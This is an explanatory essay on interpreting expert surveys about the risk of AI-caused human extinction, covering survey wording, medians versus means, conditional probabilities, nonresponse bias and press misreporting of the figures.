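# Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be derived from the share of experts who expect one?

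## How a share of experts comes to be quoted as a probability

Since 2012, research groups have repeatedly asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe for humanity. By catastrophe they usually mean human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power over the future. Newspapers and blogs often change the answers when they report them, turning a statement about how many researchers hold a view into one about how likely the event is, or the reverse.

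The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned authors at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the fourth round ("the 2024 survey") in September 2026. In that round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. Neither percentage is the probability of catastrophe, though a reader may take either for it, and getting from these figures to that probability takes several steps.

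### Three figures that look alike

A yes/no share is the fraction of respondents who say they expect a catastrophe. The publication Cybernews produced something close to this in October 2026, when it asked 103 AI researchers to choose the long-run effect they expected AI to have on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that ten of them (9.7%) chose an extremely negative effect.

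A threshold share is the fraction of respondents who give an event at least a certain probability. The 51% is the threshold share for a probability of 10%.

A pooled probability is a single figure computed from many individual probabilities, for instance by averaging them. Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they reported a pooled probability of about one in three that the arrival of superintelligent machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Of the three kinds of figure, only this one is a probability of the event, though it is still the experts' opinion.

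The share of experts who expect a catastrophe can differ from the probability they give it, because a yes/no answer doesn't record how likely they think it is. Someone who gives catastrophe a 30% chance does not expect it, and will answer no. Many researchers are in roughly this position. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68.3% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

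Suppose ten respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%. Only the last one thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not.

| Figure | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no share | one respondent in ten expects a catastrophe | 10% |
| Threshold share, at 10% | six respondents in ten give 10% or more | 60% |
| Pooled probability, median | halfway between the fifth and sixth answers | 15% |
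| Pooled probability, mean | the sum of the answers, divided by ten | 20% |

A journalist could truthfully print any of these four numbers, as long as they described correctly what it measured. If they mislabeled it, the same ten people could seem to think catastrophe improbable or more likely than not, depending on the number.

The threshold share also does not depend on how far above the threshold the answers are. If the six respondents who gave 10% or more had all given exactly 10%, the mean would drop to 7%, and if they had all given 90%, it would be 55%. The share would still be 60% in both cases.

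### Probability, averages and odds

A stated probability is the chance that one respondent gives to an event, and it expresses a degree of belief. One traditional way to define it is with a bet. A person who gives an event a 10% probability considers one euro a fair price for a ticket that pays ten euros if the event happens. Nobody could collect on extinction, so here the bet only explains what the number means. A stated probability differs from a frequency, such as the fraction of past winters with snow in a town. Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

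The mean of a set of answers is their sum divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. For answers of 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%. A few high answers raise the mean without changing the median. This effect is strong in surveys about catastrophe, because many respondents give very small probabilities and a minority give large ones. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers in 2023 for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

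A probability *p* can also be written as odds, *p*/(1−*p*), which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

The logarithm is useful because evidence adds up on this scale. If a person who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% learns something that is nine times as likely to be observed if one is coming as it is if none is coming, they should multiply their odds by nine. This moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. In log-odds, the same step adds 2.2 to −2.2, giving zero. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, which makes the scale awkward for survey work.

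### How the figures change in the retelling

One blog post reported a probability from the 2016 survey as a share of experts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for the worst, "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described this as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome".

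That account implies that nineteen in twenty experts did not expect a catastrophe. The median means that at least half of those who answered gave the worst outcome a chance of 5% or more. It doesn't show how many *predicted* it, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not. The post also gives the wrong number of experts, since 1,634 is the number of authors the researchers contacted, and 352 replied. The same paragraph of the post correctly reports the Müller and Bostrom results as chances that the experts gave, so the error probably came from condensing the result and not from misunderstanding the survey.

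Writers can also mistake the median for the mean. When the 2023 results came out, Felton (2024) wrote in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that the "mean prediction" for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, and that a version of the question limited to 100 years had the same mean. Both figures are medians. The means in the survey paper are 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high.

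Felton also quoted a sentence from the survey paper that itself contains a slip. According to that sentence, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. The caption of the paper's chart has "10% or higher" for the same shares. People answer such questions in round numbers, and many will write exactly 10%, so the two phrases can describe quite different groups. The paper's medians show that the caption is right. Only one of the three wordings had a median as high as 10%, and the 51.4% must belong to it, because a majority can't have answered 10% or higher where the median is 5%. If that majority had all answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, but it was exactly 10%.

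People who repeat a threshold share may shorten "about half of researchers give at least a 10% chance" to "researchers give a 10% chance". The short version is sometimes close to the truth, because the median is at least 10% whenever more than half of respondents give at least 10%. In the 2024 survey, 51% did, and the median was 10% (the mean was 18.2%). In the 2022 survey, nearly the same share, 48%, gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, but the median was 5% and the mean 14%, so "a 10% chance" would have been double the median and well below the mean. Treating the share itself as the probability is a larger error. Reading the 2024 survey's 51% as a 51% chance of catastrophe gives a number nearly three times the respondents' mean.

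### The statements of September 2026

These distinctions interested mainly specialists until one week in September 2026, when several well-known researchers gave figures of their own. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The next day CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that this was his own view, not an estimate by the company. Hubinger later said that the risk from the models available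 at the time was low.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit (*Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*).

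Each of these numbers is one person's stated probability, not a survey result. The people who gave them spoke up because they were worried, so an average of their numbers would not represent the opinion of the field. Their statements also concern different events. Hubinger's number was for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas Christiano spoke of losing control and gave no number.

The press coverage repeated errors made in reporting the surveys. The headline of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* omits the words "greater than", which appear in the body. Yeni Akit put Nanda's "at least 10%" under a subheading that gives just 10%. These omissions matter because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. The Los Angeles Times summary also says that more than one Anthropic researcher estimated a chance above 10% that AI will wipe out humanity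 "this decade", but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade without giving a number, and the summary seems to have combined his deadline with Hubinger's probability.

In the same month, AI Impacts published the 2024 survey, which gave journalists a figure from 1,489 respondents to set beside the individual warnings. Portfolio used it to argue that the fear was years old and reached well beyond a few outspoken insiders. The share of experts who expect a catastrophe is enough to support that argument, but not to establish how likely the catastrophe is.

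### The steps of a derivation

Getting from a survey figure to a probability of catastrophe takes six steps. Each step needs a separate assumption, and justifying one does not justify the next. For example, a high response rate is not evidence that the respondents can forecast.

1. Establish the event: what outcome the question described, over what period, and on what condition. The assumption is that respondents understood the question alike, and in the sense in which the probability will later be quoted.
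2. Examine the sample. Treating the respondents as "the experts" assumes that the people who did not reply hold similar views. Where they do not, the result suffers from nonresponse bias.
3. Compute the pooled figure from the stated probabilities, as a mean, a median or an average of log-odds. Whoever chooses among these rules assumes something about how the knowledge of different people combines.
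4. Allow for dependence. Experts are independent if, given the true outcome, one expert's error tells nothing about another's. Researchers who read the same papers are unlikely to meet that condition, and one has to assume some degree of overlap in order to say how much information a thousand answers contain.
5. Check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. Since no AI catastrophe has occurred to test against, this step assumes that performance on other questions carries over to this one.
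6. Decide on the use. A probability too rough for setting an insurance premium may be good enough for deciding whether to fund more research, and the choice assumes a view of what each kind of mistake would cost.

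## Checking what event the respondents were asked about

The 51% from the 2024 survey combines answers to three differently worded questions, and AI Impacts asked the same researchers a fourth question that mentions extinction. The four differ in the outcome they describe, its cause, the deadline and what respondents must assume. Anyone who wants a probability from such a survey first has to check which question produced the figure, because in 2023 the wording alone moved the mean answer from 9% to 19%.

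### Four questions that mention extinction

AI Impacts has asked the outcome question, the oldest of the four, since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide their probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions on the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in 2023 it added a third. In the general wording, the cause is "future AI advances". The loss-of-control wording narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 100-year wording limits the general one to the next 100 years. AI Impacts explains that each respondent gets the outcome question and one of these three, chosen at random.

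| Question | Outcome | Cause | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI | HLMI exists at some point | none |
| General wording | extinction or similar disempowerment | future AI advances | none | none |
| Loss-of-control wording | extinction or similar disempowerment | failure to control advanced AI | none | none |
| 100-year wording | extinction or similar disempowerment | future AI advances | none | 100 years |

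The 2022 and 2023 results below come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from AI Impacts' report on that year's survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as reported by Portfolio and by the Czech technology site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

| Survey | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
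|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Outcome question | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Outcome question | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General wording | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control wording | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| 2023 | Outcome question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
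| 2023 | 100-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| 2024 | General wording | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | Three wordings combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Dashes mark gaps in the comparison. The two cells with "41–50%" give lower and upper bounds. The lower bound comes from 41.2%, the lowest share for any of the three wordings in 2023. The upper bound is 50% because the median answer was 5%, so at most half of the respondents could have answered 10% or more. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

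The median for the general wording doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People's preference for round numbers explains much of the difference. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until about half of the answers are 10% or higher, and then it jumps to 10%. In 2023, at least 41% of the answers were already that high, so a fairly small shift in opinion was enough to double the median.

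The trend also depends on which question is used. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the general wording barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider invitation probably doesn't explain the drop.

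### From "extremely bad" to "disempowerment"

The outcome question gives extinction as an example, using "e.g.", so respondents decide for themselves what else is bad enough to count. One might include a lasting worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to control its population, while another thinks only of everyone dying. In the other three questions, an outcome short of extinction counts only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction and takes power away from the human species. A worldwide dictatorship run by people arguably wouldn't count, since some humans would still be in charge.

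Disempowerment also includes outcomes that some respondents wouldn't call extremely bad, such as if machines permanently made every important decision but kept people healthy and comfortable. So neither description covers every case of the other, and a figure for one can't replace a figure for the other without an argument that respondents ignored the difference.

Grace and colleagues make a version of that argument. They write that the medians for the two kinds of question are close, which might mean that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes had extinction or disempowerment in mind. Close medians are weak evidence for this, because respondents with quite different outcomes in mind could also answer 5%, a common round number. The means were also far apart in 2023.

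AI Impacts chose the phrase about disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived, so nobody can separate the two parts of an answer. A respondent who writes 10% may mean 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse. AI Impacts concedes this in its FAQ and cites some evidence that the part for literal extinction is low: several respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI researchers seem to voice more concern about other problems. If the respondents' mean for either outcome is 18.2%, their mean for extinction alone is therefore at most that, and could be much less.

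Press reports often change the definition of the event again. The Czech report gives the 18% mean for extinction or a "permanent serious weakening" of humanity, but humanity could be seriously weakened without losing control of its future. Portfolio warns its readers that the question was broader than extinction, but its summary line says "human extinction or loss of power" and omits the requirement that the loss be as permanent and severe as extinction. Someone who has only the newspaper's description may therefore attach the probability to an event the respondents weren't asked about.

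Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. The 1,321 answers to the general wording in 2023 varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models given the same question agreed far more closely, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Much of the spread among researchers must be real disagreement about the future, but some could come from researchers picturing different outcomes when they read "disempowerment", and the answers alone don't show how much.

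### Multiplying by the chance of HLMI

The outcome question yields a conditional probability, the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that HLMI exists. A person who thinks HLMI impossible can still answer 50%, meaning that it would be very dangerous if it could be built. To get an unconditional probability, one has to weigh the answer by the chance that the condition holds and then add the risk that remains if it does not. With C for catastrophe, H for HLMI, and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is

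P(C) = P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | no H) × P(no H).

The 2023 survey supplies two of these numbers. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 9% on average if HLMI exists, and their combined forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and eventually turns out extremely badly is therefore

0.50 × 0.09 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

The same forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so the same calculation gives 0.9%. Neither result is the chance of a catastrophe by that year, since respondents judged the effect of HLMI "in the long run" and the harm could come much later. Both results also exclude HLMI that arrives after that year and catastrophes caused by less capable AI.

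Estimating the total probability of an AI catastrophe, with no deadline, requires the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will ever exist. Suppose a reader puts this at 90% and gives catastrophe a 2% chance if HLMI never exists. With a 9% chance of catastrophe if HLMI does exist, the total is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 2%, or 8.3%. The case where HLMI exists contributes 8.1 percentage points of this, so the 2% guess hardly affects the total. It would matter much more to a reader who thinks HLMI is unlikely.

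The 4.5% also depends on a condition in the timing forecast. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war or an economic collapse. If a reader gives such a disruption a 20% chance, and thinks HLMI by 2047 only 20% likely in that case, the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 44%, and the final figure falls to 4.0%. The timing question also concerns when HLMI becomes feasible, while the outcome question assumes that it exists. Governments or companies could decide not to build HLMI even when it is feasible, which would lower the figure further.

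Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong probability, because the people who expect HLMI soon may be the ones who fear it. Suppose one respondent gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 20% chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives, for a combined probability of 18%. Another gives 10% and 2%, for a combined probability of 0.2%. The mean of the two combined probabilities is 9.1%, but multiplying the average answers, 50% and 11%, gives only 5.5%. Anyone who has the individual answers can avoid this error by multiplying each respondent's two probabilities before averaging.

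Respondents were not told to assume HLMI in the three question wordings behind the 51%, so those who doubt that such machines will be built can already reflect that doubt in their answers. Multiplying the 51% by the chance of HLMI would count the doubt twice. The one in three from Müller and Bostrom's survey does need to be multiplied by the chance that superintelligent machines arrive, because it is conditional on their arrival. Even then, it can't be compared with a probability of extinction, because it also covers outcomes that are merely "bad".

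The conditional and unconditional answers from 2023 do not fit together. The mean probability of catastrophe was 9% given HLMI and 16.2% without that assumption, but it should be higher given HLMI if HLMI is the main source of danger. If both questions describe the same event and HLMI has a 90% chance of ever existing, AI that never reaches HLMI would need an 81% chance of causing a catastrophe to bring the total to 16.2% (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 81% = 16.2%), which hardly anyone can believe.

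The two questions differ in what counts as a catastrophe, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents told to assume that HLMI will exist could also leave out catastrophes that strike before it does, which may explain another part. The layout of the question probably matters too. Respondents to the outcome question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so each point they gave to the worst outcome had to come from a better one. The other questions asked for a single number, so respondents didn't have to weigh catastrophe against the alternatives. It isn't obvious which layout produces the better estimate. A reader who relies on the general wording alone would miss that nearly the same group of researchers gave a mean little more than half as high when they had to spread their probability over all the outcomes.

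### A part that scored higher than the whole

In both 2022 and 2023, the loss-of-control wording had a median of 10% and the general wording a median of 5%. The loss-of-control wording shouldn't have the higher median, because the general wording covers every extinction caused by a failure to control AI as well as other routes, such as people using AI to design a virus.

AI Impacts and Grace et al. both note that each respondent saw only one of the wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves. But that doesn't explain why the loss-of-control group came out higher. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should hold much the same views on average. If they had read the questions consistently, this difference should not have appeared except by chance.

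The 2023 gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean was 19.4% among the 661 respondents asked about loss of control and 16.2% among the 1,321 asked about AI in general. Given how spread out the answers were, random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 gap was in the same direction and larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that it could have been due to chance.

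More plausibly, the wording itself raised the answers. People can judge a detailed story more probable than a broader claim that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" doesn't suggest how the disaster would happen, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" supplies a mechanism, which makes the disaster easier to imagine. Some of the people who got the general wording may not have thought of loss of control, or may not have given it full weight, and so gave lower answers than they would have on reflection. It is equally possible that the vivid wording made people overrate a remote danger. The survey doesn't show which group's answers were closer to what its members would have said after careful thought.

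This weakens an inference that AI Impacts draws from the combined data. It argues that if some respondents give at least a 5% chance to catastrophe at any time, others to catastrophe within 100 years, and others to catastrophe through one particular route, then the researchers as a whole must give the broadest event at least 5%. This holds for people whose probabilities are consistent, but when a narrow question gets higher answers than a broad one, the narrow answers are not a safe lower limit for the broad one.

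The problem looks small for the 2024 survey. The mean was 18.3% for the general wording and 18.2% for all three combined, so mixing the wordings did not noticeably inflate it. But the 51% is a share of answers to all three questions, so describing it as the share who gave 10% to any one of them is slightly inaccurate.

### No deadline, or a distant one

Two of the three wordings behind the 51% set no time limit, and the third sets a limit of 100 years, so the figure can't be compared directly with statements about the next ten years, such as the one Evan Hubinger made in September 2026. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance over the whole future may give it a 1% chance in the next decade, and would still be among the 51%.

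The deadline of 100 years made little difference in 2023. The median was 5% with or without it, and the mean was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without. Taken literally, the means put about nine tenths of the risk within the next century, which makes sense if the researchers thought the danger would come with the arrival of advanced AI and then pass. They may instead have paid little attention to the deadline. People with a loose impression of "a small but real chance" could write 5% for any period.

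The 14.4% chance over 100 years doesn't show how much of the risk falls in the next ten. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.16% a year, or 1.5% per decade. But the same respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and few people who worry about HLMI would spread the danger evenly over the years before and after it arrives. The risk in the next ten years could be well below or well above 1.5% without changing the total for the century, so a survey would need to ask about that decade directly to get an estimate for it.

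### Percentages, odds and years

The answer format can change people's answers more than the wording of the question does. The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates in different ways about the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that this lowered the answers by a factor of almost a million. Dividing 5% by a full million gives 1 in 20 million.

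If the same thing happened with AI researchers, the survey figures would be poor evidence of what they believe. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that it did. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels they must enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they meant what they wrote while those who answered 5% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. The group adds that it knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of very capable machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If seeing a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates to one in millions, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers.

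The argument about whole numbers is a good reply to the idea that people simply round up. It is weaker against the possibility that they have no definite number in mind and pick one that looks modest on whatever scale they are given, such as 5% on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment can't show that the low answers are better, because the lightning example gives people a very small number to start from and suggests that the right answer is similarly small. The treatment also combined the examples with the new format, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of odds alone. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to their respondents, though they expect expertise and training with numbers to reduce it.

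AI Impacts has run its own experiment on question format, asking AI researchers when HLMI will arrive. Half were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely HLMI was within each (AI Impacts describes both versions). In 2023, the group that named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the group that named probabilities put it 34 years away. Both formats measure points on the same curve, so consistent respondents would have given the same date.

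The effect is a factor of two, far less than a million, but it carries over to the conditional calculation. AI Impacts gave the two formats equal weight to reach its forecast of 2047. Using only the named years would put the chance of HLMI by 2047 above 50% and raise the 4.5% figure, while using only the named probabilities would lower that figure. The date also moves by decades if the question is about automating every occupation instead of every task.

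A survey at Harvard University shows how hard such effects are to isolate when several things change at once. Its organizers adapted the general wording of 2023 for the audience of a public event on AI risk, added a parenthetical remark about AI development going "unimpeded", and offered ranges instead of a blank field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper lists the changed wording and format among the possible causes, along with the self-selected audience, the difference between the two populations and the more than two years between the surveys, but the data don't show how much each contributed to the 34-point difference.

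### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the 2023 survey's questions presuppose the danger they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents his objection as a claim about framing, that asking respondents how likely AI is to cause extinction promotes a certain view of AI before they answer.

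Strictly, this is true of only part of the survey. The outcome question tells respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a researcher who thinks HLMI is a confused idea has no good way to answer it. But it offers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and respondents gave the good ones most of their probability. The three versions of the extinction question ask respondents to assume only that AI will advance, and they allow 0% as an answer.

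The objection is stronger if it claims that asking the question may influence the answer. Someone who had never considered whether AI could cause human extinction may take the question as a sign that serious people think it likely enough to ask about. The loss-of-control result lends this some support, because respondents gave higher answers when AI Impacts named a mechanism.

In its general defense of the method, AI Impacts says that it tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that it asked half of the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction at all. It also stresses that four different questions produced medians of 5% or 10%. Asking about everyday risks first makes it less likely that the survey as a whole steered people toward extinction. The agreement between the four questions doesn't resolve Dietterich's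 objection, because all four mention extinction, which could raise the answers to each of them.

There is only rough evidence of how researchers respond without prompting. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. This 3% and the 51% measure different things, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still be more worried about fake videos, which are already here. Testing Dietterich's objection would require asking random halves of the same group for the same probability, one half with the suggestive context and the other without it.

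In another question in the 2024 survey, 46% of respondents rated a powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. That share is close to the 51%, but it doesn't imply a probability. Grace and colleagues noted of the same question in 2023 that people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Smaller catastrophes

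Other surveys use "catastrophic" for far smaller events. In June 2026, a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, surveyed 272 experts on AI risks. In that study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses.

A million people are about one in eight thousand of the world's population. The COVID-19 pandemic killed several times that many, and single hurricanes have caused more than $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack on payment systems or power grids might pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, and humanity would recover from it. Since human extinction would also kill more than a million people, a consistent expert must give the Delphi event at least as high a probability as extinction, and could reasonably give it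 a probability many times higher. For example, an expert could consistently give "catastrophic" harm in this sense a probability of 30% and extinction 0.1%. Averaging the Delphi results with those of AI Impacts therefore doesn't estimate the probability of either event.

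## Checking whose opinions the share represents

The 2024 survey covers 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues, according to AI Impacts, and 1,489 of them answered one of the three wordings of the extinction question. SMARTmania reports that about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Anyone who quotes the 51% as the view of AI researchers therefore assumes that the nine in ten who didn't reply would have answered similarly. Anyone who calls it the view of "the experts" also assumes that people who publish conference papers are the right people to ask.

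### What a response rate of one in ten leaves open

Let *r* be the fraction of invited researchers who respond, *s* the share of respondents who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and *t* the share of nonrespondents who would have done so. The share among everyone invited is

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *t*.

With *r* at 10% and *s* at 51%, the first term is 5.1 percentage points. Nobody knows *t*, so without further evidence, the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 5.1%, if no nonrespondents would have answered 10% or more, to 95.1%, if all of them would have.

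Inviting more people wouldn't narrow the range, because its width depends only on the response rate. Sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in a random sample, is separate and much smaller, at about 2.5 percentage points in either direction for a random sample of 1,489 people. If a press report gives only the number of respondents, readers can estimate the sampling error but not the larger uncertainty from nonresponse.

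The two extremes assume that every nonrespondent would have answered on the same side of 10%. It is more realistic to ask how much more likely worried researchers were to reply than the others. Suppose a survey goes to 300 people, of whom 100 give catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 200 give it less. If a fifth of the first group and a tenth of the second reply, each group supplies 20 answers. The share among respondents is then 50%, although the share among all 300 is a third.

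Dividing the odds of the observed share by the factor corrects for such a difference. A share of 51% has odds of 1.04, so if the factor is two, the corrected odds are 0.52, which is a share of 34%.

| How likely researchers at 10% or more were to reply, relative to the others | Share among all invited |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
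| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Five times as likely | 17% |

The 2024 median of 10% is even more sensitive to who replies than the share is. It stays at 10% only if at least half of the researchers answer 10% or more, and only 51% did. If researchers who would give those answers were just 1.05 times as likely to reply as the rest, the median among everyone invited would be below 10%. It would probably be back at 5%, because people tend to choose round numbers.

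### Evidence about the people who didn't reply

When the 2023 results came out, a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who responded. The lower rows of the table cover this case.

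Grace and colleagues took several steps to keep opinions from influencing who took part. They found email addresses for 20,066 authors from six publication venues and wrote to them all, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. Of the addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied.

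The response figures give some evidence that the questions about extinction did not drive people away. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest finished. Even if all 492 would have put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, including them would have lowered the share who put it at 10% or more only from 38% to 32%.

About 82% of the people with working addresses never opened the questionnaire, so we can learn little about them directly from the low dropout rate. AI Impacts argues indirectly that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit on reaching those questions, and few did. But someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for it has a reason to finish that someone looking at an unopened email doesn't have.

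Grace and colleagues also used public data to compare 369 randomly chosen respondents with 589 randomly chosen nonrespondents. The groups that replied less often mostly gave answers similar to those of the other groups.

| Group | Participation in 2023 | How its members answered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as academics |
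| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | less probability for extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% overall |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | median of 10% among those who graduated in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

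Weighting each group by its share of the researchers would change the result little. More answers from Asia would raise the figures slightly, and more answers from women would make them less extreme, but the second effect would be small because women were only about a tenth of the researchers.

The comparison can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, because public records list a person's citations and employer but not how worried the person is. Two researchers with the same career can hold opposite views on extinction, and only one of them may have wanted to take the survey. The differences in the table show how strongly an ordinary trait can influence participation. Men were roughly one and a half times as likely to reply as women. If worry about AI had a similar effect in 2024, correcting for it would lower the 51% to about 41%.

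The AI Impacts FAQ includes a more direct test, based on respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the 5% wasn't produced by people who took part because they were worried. It doesn't show the same for the 2024 median of 10%, and it doesn't account for people who skipped the survey because they found the subject silly or harmful.

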